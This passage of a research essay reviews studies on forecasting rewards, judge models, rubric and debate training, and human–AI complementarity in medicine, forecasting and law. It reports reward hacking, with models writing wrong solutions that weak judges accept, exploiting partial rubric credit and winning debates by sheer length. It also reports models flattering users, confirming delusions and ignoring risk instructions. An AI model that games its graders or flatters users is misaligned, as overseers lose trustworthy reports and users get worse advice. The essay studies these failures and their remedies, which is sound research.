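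These studies suggest that a developer can influence how much a forecasting reward improves a model as an agent. If a separate program supplies the evidence, the reward mostly improves judgment and may make the model search less. If the model gathers its own evidence, the reward also trains it to act. However, leaving research out of the training makes the forecasts worse. On the events in Forecast-Dojo, GLM-4.5-Air scored 0.626 after AlphaBet's training and 0.765 after training with OpenForecaster's recipe. A laboratory that wanted the best forecasts would probably train the model to gather its own evidence.

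Agent research sometimes uses "forecasting" in a quite different sense, to mean a model predicting its own next actions. In *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) add this kind of prediction to the usual reward for success. Whenever the model succeeds at a task, it goes back to each step and learns to predict the whole sequence of actions that came next. On a set of simulated science tasks, the method needed as little as half the practice of standard training. It also improved overall results on shopping and app-use tests, but not on a set of airline service tasks.

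Here, learning to forecast does make the model a better agent, because it forecasts its own next five clicks, and that forecast is a plan. But we can learn little from this result about rewards for judgment, because a model can acquire this skill without learning anything about elections, and one that predicts elections well may not be good at choosing its own actions.

### From a forecast to a bet

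Prediction markets test whether a model can act well on what it believes. A contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents implies a chance of about 60%. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on the prediction market Kalshi for 57 days, starting in January. Every 15 to 45 minutes, a model could look at prices, search the web, and buy or sell, and nobody overruled its decisions.

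All six models lost money. The best, GLM-4.7, lost 16.0%, and the worst, Grok 4.1 Fast, lost 30.8%. Claude Opus 4.5 made 886 trades and lost 25.9%.

The models could have been nearly as good at forecasting as the market and still lost money steadily, because a trader has to forecast better than the market price to make a profit. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and a model buys it because it puts the chance at 60%. If the model is right, it gains 10 cents on average. If the market is right, the model gains nothing on average, and if it sells the contract early, it loses the gap between the buying and selling prices, often 2 to 5 cents. The model buys only when it disagrees with the market, so its mistakes are concentrated in the trades it makes.

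Zhang and colleagues found that the accuracy of a model's first bet on a question was closely related to its final results, but the amount of research it did was not. Judgment therefore mattered, but so did how models managed their money. When models added to an existing bet, some won more than 80% of the time and others less than 40%.

We can't tell how much of the loss came from bad forecasts and how much from bad trading, because Zhang and colleagues did not score the models' probabilities separately. The size of the loss also depended on the setting. In the last month, the same models also traded on Polymarket, where they could choose from all the questions on the site, and they lost only 1.1% on average. One of them made no trades. Developers have since released several generations of stronger models, and some forecasting companies that spoke to Alexander say their systems make money.

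*Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two other experiments that separate forecasting from trading more clearly. On the Prophet Arena benchmark, leading models gave probabilities about as good as the market's but still failed to break even. In a 2025 experiment, Jang and colleagues rewarded a model for correctly predicting a financial market. Its accuracy improved, but its trading returns got worse, and the most accurate version lost 14.8%.

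A more accurate trader can lose more money than a less accurate one because profit also depends on the price of each contract. A trader who buys ten contracts at 95 cents each and is right about nine gains 45 cents on the winners and loses 95 cents on the other, for a net loss of 50 cents. A trader who buys ten contracts at 20 cents each and is right about only three gains $2.40 on the winners and loses $1.40 on the rest, for a profit of $1. A reward for accuracy would favor the first trader. Xu and colleagues point out that M6, an earlier forecasting competition, also showed that predictive skill and profitable decisions are different things, so the problem isn't limited to language models.

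### How much a few rules can add

If good forecasts don't automatically lead to good actions, how hard is it to turn them into good actions? Wang and colleagues studied this with a trading system called Raven-Agent. They took the forecasts it had already made on Polymarket and replayed them with different betting rules. The forecasts and prices stayed the same, so any difference in results came from the rules.

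| Rule for placing bets | Trades | Return |
|---|---|---|
| $10 on every forecast that promised a profit | 58 | −10.7% |
| The same trades, with more money where the model disagreed more with the market | 58 | −55.5% |
| $10 wherever the disagreement was more than 5 percentage points | 48 | −9.3% |
| $10 on trades that passed Raven-Agent's checks | 42 | −4.7% |
| The trades that passed, with Raven-Agent's own stakes | 42 | +15.9% |

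The checks are ordinary computer code. They reject a trade if the market data is old, if the model isn't confident, if too few people are trading, or if too much money already depends on the same event. The stakes come from a formula that the engineer John Kelly published in 1956. With *p* for the model's probability and *c* for the price, Raven-Agent bets

stake = ¼ × (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*) × money available

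In March 2026, for example, the model estimated an 82% chance that oil would not reach $100 by the end of the month, while the market price for that outcome was 34.6 cents. Kelly's full formula would have put 72.5% of the money on this bet. Raven-Agent's version reduced the share to 18.1% to allow for error in the model's probability.

The second row of the table shows why this caution matters. Where the model disagreed most with the market, it was often badly wrong, and betting more on those forecasts turned a modest loss into a very large one. Telling a model to be careful may not be enough. Wang and colleagues note that the models in Prediction Arena frequently ignored advice about risk in their instructions, but the software prevented them from putting more than 15% of their money into one market.

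The 15.9% gain comes from only 42 trades. Wang and colleagues estimate a 95% range of 3.8% to 30.0% and call the results preliminary. The trades also came from the system's own past use, so new trades would be a better test. When Wang and colleagues added 90 earlier trades and bet $10 on each, the return was 5.9%, with a range that included losses.

The forecasts were also poor, with a Brier score of 0.329. Even those that passed the checks scored 0.258, slightly worse than always forecasting 50%. The replay therefore doesn't show how the same rules would work with an excellent forecaster, though better forecasts would presumably help.

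Both sides can use these results. People who favor judgment rewards can point out that forecasting skill alone did not produce good traders. A laboratory could improve the forecasts that people read without automatically creating an agent that acts well on them, because someone still has to decide which forecasts to use and how much to risk. People who worry about agents can answer that Raven-Agent made these decisions with a short list of rules. The rules required no further training of the model, and anyone with the forecasts could write similar ones.

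The worry that training a model to forecast also makes it a better agent is strongest where actions are simple and frequent. A trader mainly decides whether to buy and how much, and a formula can calculate both from a probability. Similarly, an agent that keeps a warehouse stocked can turn a demand forecast fairly directly into an order. Better forecasts can improve such agents almost at once. Running a company or negotiating a treaty involves actions that nobody can list in advance, and no short formula turns a probability into a plan. The gap between forecasting and acting probably limits how much better forecasts improve agents there, although it may shrink as models get better at planning for other reasons.

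### From advice to conduct

Training a model's judgment might also change how it acts. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' misbehavior then fell to about zero on a test in which they had to act in fictional dilemmas themselves. Training directly on cases like those in the test instead also improved test scores, but separate audits of the models' behavior showed no improvement.

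This is the clearest case so far of advice training that affected a model's actions, and it supports the worried view's claim that the judgment a model learns as an adviser carries over to its actions as an agent. But the training made the model a better-behaved agent, not a more capable one. People who mainly fear that agents will act badly should count this as a benefit, even though it improves agents. Those who fear that agents will replace people might not, because employers would presumably give a well-behaved agent more to do.

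Other kinds of training may not have the same effect. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues also trained on advice about right and wrong, which a forecasting reward leaves out. The Brier score is the same whether a model predicts a famine to prevent it or to profit from it, so there is little reason to think training on forecasts would make an agent behave better.

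## Whether models trained to judge end up training agents

A research plan or a legal strategy can't be checked against events the way a forecast can, so developers use a judge model, which grades or criticizes what people or other models produce. People who want AI to improve human decisions have a good reason to build one, since a model that can tell a sound plan from a weak one could review a minister's plan before it takes effect. However, developers can also use its grades to train another model to write the plan itself.

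### From grading plans to writing them

The process has four steps:

1. Experts grade examples of some kind of work, or write down what good work contains, and developers train or instruct a judge model to apply those standards.
2. A second model attempts the work many times, and the judge grades every attempt.
3. Training makes the attempts with the best grades more likely, just as it does with correct answers in mathematics.
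4. The second model can then do the work without the judge or the experts.

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, used this process to train a model to plan research. Running every proposed experiment was infeasible, so they took their standards from published papers. A language model read each paper, described up to three problems its researchers had faced, and listed 15 features that a good plan for each would need. Another model chose the best problem from each paper and cut its list to 10. This produced 6,872 training problems in machine learning. One was how to rewrite the manuals of software tools so that language models can use the tools properly, and one feature the plan needed was a way to decide when to stop revising.

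The model in training, a 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen, saw only the problem. The judge was a copy of the same model from before the training, but it also saw the checklist, which made grading a plan much easier than writing one. It credited a criterion only if that part of the plan also met seven general standards, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws. The reward was

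reward = (criteria met / criteria listed) − penalty

where the penalty is 1 if the plan is longer than 750 words or badly formatted, and 0 otherwise. A plan that meets 7 of its 10 criteria earns 0.7, or −0.3 if it is too long. Goel and colleagues added the limit because plans had grown much longer in early experiments. A longer plan is more likely to touch on every criterion.

Afterward, 25 machine-learning experts compared plans from the trained and original models on 100 new problems. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time. Its plans scored an average of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the original model's.

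| Which plan is better in this respect? | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Addresses the requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Sound investigation | 72.5% |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless steps | 36.4% |

The trained model lost on clarity and feasibility, which matter a lot to whoever carries out the plan. The judge was apparently bad at detecting wasted effort. After about 120 training steps, the judge's grades kept rising, but grades from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, began to lag behind them, so Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100.

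Goel and colleagues intended the model to assist researchers, who would set the goal and refine the plan before anyone carried it out. Used that way, it supports human judgment. But agents also need to plan, and the planning skill was fairly general, since a version trained only on medical problems improved its scores on machine-learning problems by 15%. Goel and colleagues suggest that the same kind of reward could train systems that search for information and run code. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used a similar loop for choosing what to study. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, they trained a judge to predict which of two papers would get more citations, then used its predictions to train a model that proposes research ideas.

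### Replacing the human graders

DeepSeek trained the judge as well as the model that learned from it. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, wanted to reward whole proofs, because a model can reach the right number through bad reasoning, and many theorems have no number to check. Mathematical experts scored sample proofs 1 if they were complete, 0.5 if they had minor gaps, and 0 if they had a fatal flaw. The judge learned to match them, with a reward of

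1 − |judge's score − experts' score|

Under this reward, a judge could give a bad proof the correct score, invent the errors it listed, and still receive the full reward. The experts therefore graded the judge's criticisms too, and a third model learned from those grades to check whether the errors were real. When the third model's verdicts became part of the judge's reward, its average rating of the criticisms' quality rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

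The proof-writing model then had to write a proof and assess it. Its reward was

0.76 × proof's score + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment

The model earns up to 0.24 for a worthless proof if it correctly rates the proof as worthless, and nothing if it rates the proof as perfect. The best way for it to earn more is to find and fix the mistakes before finishing.

At first, people labeled the hardest new proofs with help from AI. In the last two rounds of training, the automated system did all the labeling. It examined each proof many times and repeatedly checked the errors it found to confirm them. The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. The same model wrote the proofs and judged them, so a skill first developed for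 grading proofs had become part of a system that could work alone.

This is strong evidence that the loop can work, but mathematics is a favorable case because experts largely agree on whether a proof is valid. Experts agree much less about advice on economic sanctions or a change of career, so a model trained to judge that advice would have less reliable grades to learn from, and developers would find it harder to tell when the model could safely replace people.

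### Gaming the checklist

A model can also earn good grades without doing good work. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a question that shows how this might happen, about how much sodium bicarbonate a doctor should give a patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the safe initial dose is about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause harm.

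The checklist has seven criteria worth 5.3 points in total. Each essential criterion is worth 1.0, each important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. Suppose an answer applies the formula and uses the patient's data correctly but then recommends all 780 units. It earns (1.0 + 0.7) / 5.3 = 0.32. Another criterion requires the step-by-step calculation followed by the safer dose. If the judge grants that criterion because the steps are there and overlooks the missing safer dose, the reward rises to 0.45, and training reinforces an answer that recommends five times the safe amount.

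In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that this error, crediting a criterion that the answer only partly meets, made up about a third of all mistaken credits. They trained small models on medical and scientific questions and compared the training judge's decisions with those of three stronger models. Whenever the training judge credited a criterion that it had not credited at the previous check, they looked at whether all three stronger models rejected it.

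With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the share of new credits that all three rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. The weak judge's own scores kept rising even after the answers had stopped improving.

The checklists also left things out, and a stronger judge did not solve this problem. When the three strong models used the checklist, they preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained about 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness. About 90% of the checklists' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% rewarded them for being accurate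 or leaving something out. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this is because listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead.

Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once and relied on models to judge the results. In Goel's study, by contrast, human experts preferred the trained model's plans. Goel's team limited the length of the plans, checked each criterion against general standards and stopped training early. Any of these might explain the better result, but neither team compared their effects.

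These findings also cast some doubt on earlier successes. Gunjal and colleagues reported that models trained with checklist-based rewards scored up to 31% higher on a test of medical conversations than models trained with a single overall grade. But GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so part of the gain may come from answers that suit that judge. Their gain of up to 7% on multiple-choice science questions is smaller but more convincing.

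Researchers are working on remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes randomly leaving out some criteria so that the checklist varies during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty criteria before training starts. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately gave judges known biases to see when a model began to exploit those biases.

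Another remedy is debate, in which a critic argues that an answer is wrong before the judge decides. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind on mathematics problems. A weaker model judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favor, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. Without a critic, the solver soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training with an answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training with an answer key.

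The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials it won almost every exchange by writing at great length, until Kenton and colleagues capped its output. They used mathematics only because they could check the results. They see the greatest need for debate in tasks without an answer key, including open-ended research and difficult value judgments. If debate works there, developers will be able to train models without human involvement on the kinds of judgment that today's automatic checks don't cover.

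So reward hacking is only a partial obstacle to the process that worries critics. It also worsens the advice that people receive, since a patient gains nothing from a longer and less accurate answer. Fixing it would improve both the reviews that people get and the reward used to train agents.

### The same critics beside a human reviewer

Debate and critique began largely as ways to help people supervise AI. For example, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to help the contractors who rated ChatGPT's code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers, compared several critiques of each answer, and rated how useful the critiques were. OpenAI then trained the critic on those ratings.

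Contractors preferred the models' critiques to those of other contractors 63% of the time on naturally occurring errors. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", mostly in non-coding tasks.

The critic sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many real bugs as the critic did alone but reported fewer imaginary ones, often because they deleted its bad suggestions. The critic augmented the contractors' work in the ordinary sense, but OpenAI's purpose was to get better ratings for training, and the contractors' verdicts went into a training run.

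Later experiments tested whether debate helps people reach correct conclusions, and it raised accuracy in both human studies described earlier. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also reports that people's accuracy did not improve when they questioned a single AI adviser that had to defend an assigned answer (51% before and 49% after). Combining several people's verdicts after a debate helped the most. When the researchers gave more weight to confident votes, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate added nothing. These are ways to get better decisions from people, and none involves training a model.

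*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that one independent critique provided most of the benefit of a full debate. The critique helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. The judges in that study were AI models working on code and logic. If the same holds for people, an organization could get most of the benefit of a debate from one good critique and a reviewer who checks it.

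People already work with critics of this kind. Trębacz (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, reports that OpenAI's review model examines every change to the company's internal code, and that over 80% of developers' reactions to it are positive. The model is meant to help people keep up with the amount of code that AI writes. But Trębacz warns that developers may rely on it too much and that models may learn to game its checks. The same model writes and reviews the code, so training that improves its reviewing could also improve its writing.

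Accuracy and cost both give developers a reason to remove people from the process. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people were 78.5% accurate after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves. The better AI judges in the 2026 study were far more accurate than people even before the debate, but that comparison is unfair because the researchers made sure about half of the people started with a false belief about the topic.

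Developers still have a reason to keep people involved. When seven copies of one model discussed a debate, those in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, those in the minority gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones. A developer who replaces human reviewers with many copies of one judge may therefore get more agreement without more accuracy.

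### The precedent of human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward model to train assistants on people's preferences, is an earlier version of the same loop. Paul Christiano worked on it from 2017 to 2020, mostly at OpenAI, as a basic safety method that would prepare the way for harder ones such as debate. OpenAI then used RLHF in making ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its release.

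In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano defended RLHF research, arguing that researchers can't study the harder problems productively until they have tried the simple solutions. He also thought the commercial effect was small, because training a model to imitate good conversations would have worked nearly as well and others would have developed RLHF before long. He believed that avoiding RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and made later progress more abrupt. He guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

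One commenter strongly disagreed, arguing that RLHF was close to the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's success had been worth roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Others gave more credit to a stronger underlying model and to a free, convenient chat window. One commenter took Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious for hostile replies, as evidence that a chatbot without RLHF was not a viable product, but this relied on a guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

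The two sides disagreed less once they compared numbers. One respondent accepted that ChatGPT might have increased total AI investment by 2 to 5%, and estimated that its release sped up the arrival of advanced AI by one to four weeks. The first commenter thought this money would speed up advanced AI more than most AI investment would. Another critic argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had achieved nothing for safety either. The answer was that doing something sooner, or in a different way, can still matter.

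Nobody in this exchange denied that RLHF, which was developed partly for safety, had made commercial AI more useful. Its developers' intentions did not limit what companies did with it, and there is little reason to expect judge models to be different. But RLHF's best-known product was an assistant that answers people's questions, which is closer to a judgment-support tool than to an agent. Agents that write software on their own came later and owed a great deal to automatic checks. Training with a judge therefore doesn't always favor agents. A judge that grades long tasks from beginning to end directly produces a better agent, while one that grades advice produces a better adviser, though developers can connect that adviser to an agent.

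### Where the grades go

Finnveden's hope that oversight methods will help understanding more than building depends on how people use a judge. A person can reject the judge's criticism or use it to improve a decision. When the same criticism is used in training, it changes a model that may later do the work without that person. People need reasons as well as a number, as they do with forecasts, so clear and accurate explanations give a judge some value to them beyond its grades.

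A model's developer decides which judges to use in training it. The people who built the judge have much less control, especially if they publish their work. Goel's and Gunjal's teams both released their problems and checklists, which helps other researchers test the methods but also lets anyone train on them. A group that wanted its judge to help people first could keep the checklist private and sell reviews to ministries, hospitals or companies. A customer could still submit thousands of drafts written by a model and train the model on the grades. The group could forbid this in its terms, but it would have trouble telling a customer who wanted many second opinions from one who was training an agent.

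## Whether better advice improves people's decisions or makes people unnecessary

A ministry that buys an AI's reviews benefits only if its officials make better decisions after reading them. If the AI would decide better without the officials, the ministry has a reason to stop consulting them. The hopeful case for judgment rewards therefore depends on people making better decisions with a better adviser and still contributing something the adviser lacks. Researchers call it complementarity when a person and an AI together do better than either would alone.

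### When advice helps and when it hurts

Even an informative adviser can make a person's decisions worse. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, show that the benefit of advice, meaning the fall in a person's expected error, works out as

benefit = value of what the AI adds − cost of using it badly

The value of the AI's information is how much a person's decision would improve if she combined it perfectly with her own. The loss from using it badly is the gap between that ideal decision and the one she actually makes.

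An AI's accuracy can be a poor guide to how much it adds to a person's judgment. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from one of them means only a 6.5% chance of disease. If both flag the same patient and they looked at different evidence, the chance is 83.1%, which may be enough to justify treatment. If the AI read the same X-ray in the same way as the doctor, its agreement would add almost no information.

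People often miss this difference and treat two opinions as independent when both rest on the same evidence. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect, and a simple example shows how much it can hurt accuracy. Suppose a planner and an AI are each estimating the price of a bridge. With no evidence, the expected squared error is 1. The planner has 20 equally useful clues, which reduce her error to 0.5. The AI also has 20 clues, but the planner already knows 16 of them.

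If she allowed for the overlap, the AI's estimate would reduce her error to 0.474. Instead she reacts as if she had 40 separate clues, when there are only 24, and her error comes to 0.511:

benefit = (0.500 − 0.474) − (0.511 − 0.474) = 0.026 − 0.037 = −0.011

She would have done better without the advice. If she had known only 4 of the AI's clues, the same mistake would have made very little difference, and her error would have fallen to 0.378.

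More generally, let *a* be the number of clues the AI has, divided by 20, and let *s* be the share of them that the planner already knows. By Amin and colleagues' formula, her error with advice is

1 / (2 + *a*) + 2*sa* / (2 + *a*)²

and the AI's error alone is 1 / (1 + *a*). The table applies these formulas to weaker and stronger AIs.

| AI's clues | Already known to the planner | Planner alone | Planner with AI | AI alone | Smallest error |
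|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.500 | 0.528 | 0.667 | Planner alone |
| 20 | 16 | 0.500 | 0.511 | 0.500 | Planner or AI alone |
| 25 | 20 | 0.500 | 0.497 | 0.444 | AI alone |
| 10 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.432 | 0.667 | Planner with AI |
| 25 | 5 | 0.500 | 0.355 | 0.444 | Planner with AI |
| 80 | 16 | 0.500 | 0.211 | 0.200 | AI alone |

When the planner already knows four fifths of what the AI knows, the best arrangement switches from the planner alone to the AI alone as the AI improves, and it is never best for the AI to assist her. In this example, the same is true whenever the overlap is above three quarters. If the overlap is between a half and three quarters, a weak AI's advice does harm, a better AI's advice helps, and a very good AI should decide alone. If the overlap is below a half, advice always helps, but a strong enough AI still does better without her.

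These results depend on the planner's mistake. If she used the AI's estimate perfectly, advice could never hurt her, and she would never do worse than the AI alone. Amin and colleagues also assume that as AI improves, the overlap stays about the same. That is plausible while models keep learning from the same sources, but people can change what they pay attention to. A doctor who leaves the scans to an AI and spends longer talking to patients will know more things that the AI doesn't.

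Amin and colleagues recommend training AI to predict what people miss. Rewarding accuracy alone does not do this, because it rewards a model as much for learning something its users already know as for learning something new to them. A better Brier score could therefore bring an AI closer to replacing its users without making it much more useful to them.

### What experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, most of which used older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better.

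Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. In one group of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI.

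This is a problem for the hopeful case, because training that improves an AI's judgment will make more tasks resemble the hotel reviews. In those tasks, the advice still helps the person, but an employer who cares only about accuracy would do better to use the AI alone.

Early evidence from forecasting was more encouraging. Xu and colleagues describe a preregistered trial from 2024 in which an AI assistant improved people's forecasts even when the researchers had instructed it to be overconfident. The trial did not establish why. People may have learned from the assistant or just thought harder about the questions.

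In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Their October results cover 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which appeared in the earlier analysis. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap and the tasks were different. Only 171 comparisons included a test of the AI alone, and leaving out unusual experiments reduces the shortfall to 0.20. Still, newer AI has clearly not made complementarity the normal result. An exploratory analysis found that people gained more when they and the AI handled different parts of a task, which fits Amin and colleagues' point about overlap.

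Medicine shows more clearly what happened as models improved, because several trials tested doctors, doctors with AI, and AI alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which access to GPT-4 barely changed physicians' scores on written cases. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues then tried a more structured approach with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI each made a diagnosis, and the AI summarized where they agreed and disagreed.

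The third trial used a stronger model, GPT-5. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave 97 doctors difficult kidney cases with no list of answers to choose from. Doctors in the AI group answered, saw GPT-5's suggestions and could then revise their answers. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three.

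| Trial | AI | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written cases, reviewed by Sánchez | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | Custom GPT | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

Doctors' gain from AI grew from 2 percentage points to about 20, but the AI alone still scored about 20 points higher than the doctors it helped. The trials differed in more than the strength of the model, because doctors without AI could use their usual reference sources in the GPT-4 trial but had none in the kidney trial. The doctors in Everett's trial came closest to the AI's own score, with a gap small enough to be due to chance, so how advice reaches a doctor may matter as much as the model.

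Most of the loss in the kidney trial came from doctors rejecting good advice. In 178 cases GPT-5 was right and the doctor's first answer was wrong, and doctors corrected only 85 of them. Bad advice did little damage. Of the 69 answers doctors first got right, only one became wrong after a mistaken suggestion. Before seeing any advice, doctors in the AI group got 25.4% of their answers right, compared with 37.2% for doctors working without AI. They may have made less effort because they knew help was coming, though the trial did not test this.

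Training might help doctors use AI advice better. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial in which doctors who had taken a course on AI scored 71.4% with a model's help, compared with 42.6% for those without that help. But Sánchez describes another trial in which doctors with similar training still followed a model's wrong advice.

The strongest evidence that AI improves medical decisions comes from narrower tasks. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, AI-supported mammogram reading detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. It also reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, so decisions improved while people did less of the work. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

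### Forecasters, lawyers and stock managers

A small forecasting experiment suggests that averages can hide big differences between people. For *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) recruited students and other adults in Berkeley to forecast live Polymarket questions in teams of three. Some teams could consult an AI model, and Ming later sorted their members by how they had used it. The scores are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so always answering 50% gives a score of 25.

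| Forecasters | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Mostly copied the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| Worked through the question with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 5.5 |
| Market price | – | 3.5 |

Overall, the people with AI averaged about 13.6, hardly better than people without it and much worse than the AI alone. The nine who worked through questions with the AI did better than any of the four models. They explored what might prevent the expected outcome, while the model handled the data. They were also more curious and more willing to admit they might be wrong. People who only wanted the AI to confirm their guess did worse than people with no AI, which is worrying because many organizations ask their staff to use AI in roughly this way.

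These groups are tiny, and Ming calls the study a pilot. Because Ming sorted people into groups after watching them work, the results can't show that using the AI differently would have made the others more accurate. The AI was also much weaker than the best available. Now that leading bots roughly match professional forecasters on short-term questions, an ordinary person may find it harder to add anything to the AI's forecasts.

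Trials of AI in legal work have more often measured time saved. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) mentions a study of 206 law students in which AI highlighting cut the time for a task by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone brought no gain. The paper's own randomized trial found that an AI assistant made people faster and more accurate at reviewing debt collection cases. This is good evidence of augmentation, but complementarity also requires that people using the AI outperform the AI alone.

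People and AI sometimes do better together than either does alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people managed stock with suggestions from a language model, which drew on a standard planning algorithm. They scored 0.534, compared with 0.484 for the better of two alternatives, a person using the algorithm or the language model using it. Adding a person raised the score by about 10%, which shows that people and AI can complement each other even in a task with plenty of data, though the experiments covered only three test cases.

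Stronger models have probably increased how much people benefit from AI advice, at least in medicine, but they have not reliably made keeping a person involved better than using the AI alone. A laboratory that rewards better AI judgment can expect the advice to be useful, but it can expect people to remain part of the best arrangement only if they know something the AI doesn't and use its advice well.

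### Advice that people like and later regret

Ming also tested a model that refused to give answers and asked questions instead. Of its users, 30% worked through the problems themselves, compared with 21% in the main experiment. But users rated their satisfaction at only 1 or 2 out of 10, and people who would otherwise have copied an answer did no better than people without AI. Developers who train an adviser on what users like may therefore get one that does users' thinking for them.

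In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm of this kind in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They define a person as disempowered to the extent that she has false beliefs, makes value judgments that are not really her own, or acts against her values. It is rarely clear from a transcript what someone truly values, so Claude models rated each conversation's potential to disempower the person rather than proven harm.

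Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which includes Claude confirming a delusion, made up 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000 daily. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those about software, so the risk was therefore highest where people wanted judgment. Some of them sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

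Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was well below average when users had visibly acted against their values, but above average when they had come to believe something false, presumably because they hadn't noticed.

A reward based on immediate approval could therefore favor advice that flatters people or makes their choices for them. Sharma and colleagues tested one reward model for this, using 360 invented prompts that invited Claude to take over a decision. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and used the reward model to choose among them. Choosing from more answers did not much change how often the chosen answer was disempowering. The reward model did not simply reproduce users' apparent preference for disempowering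 answers, but it did not counteract that preference either.

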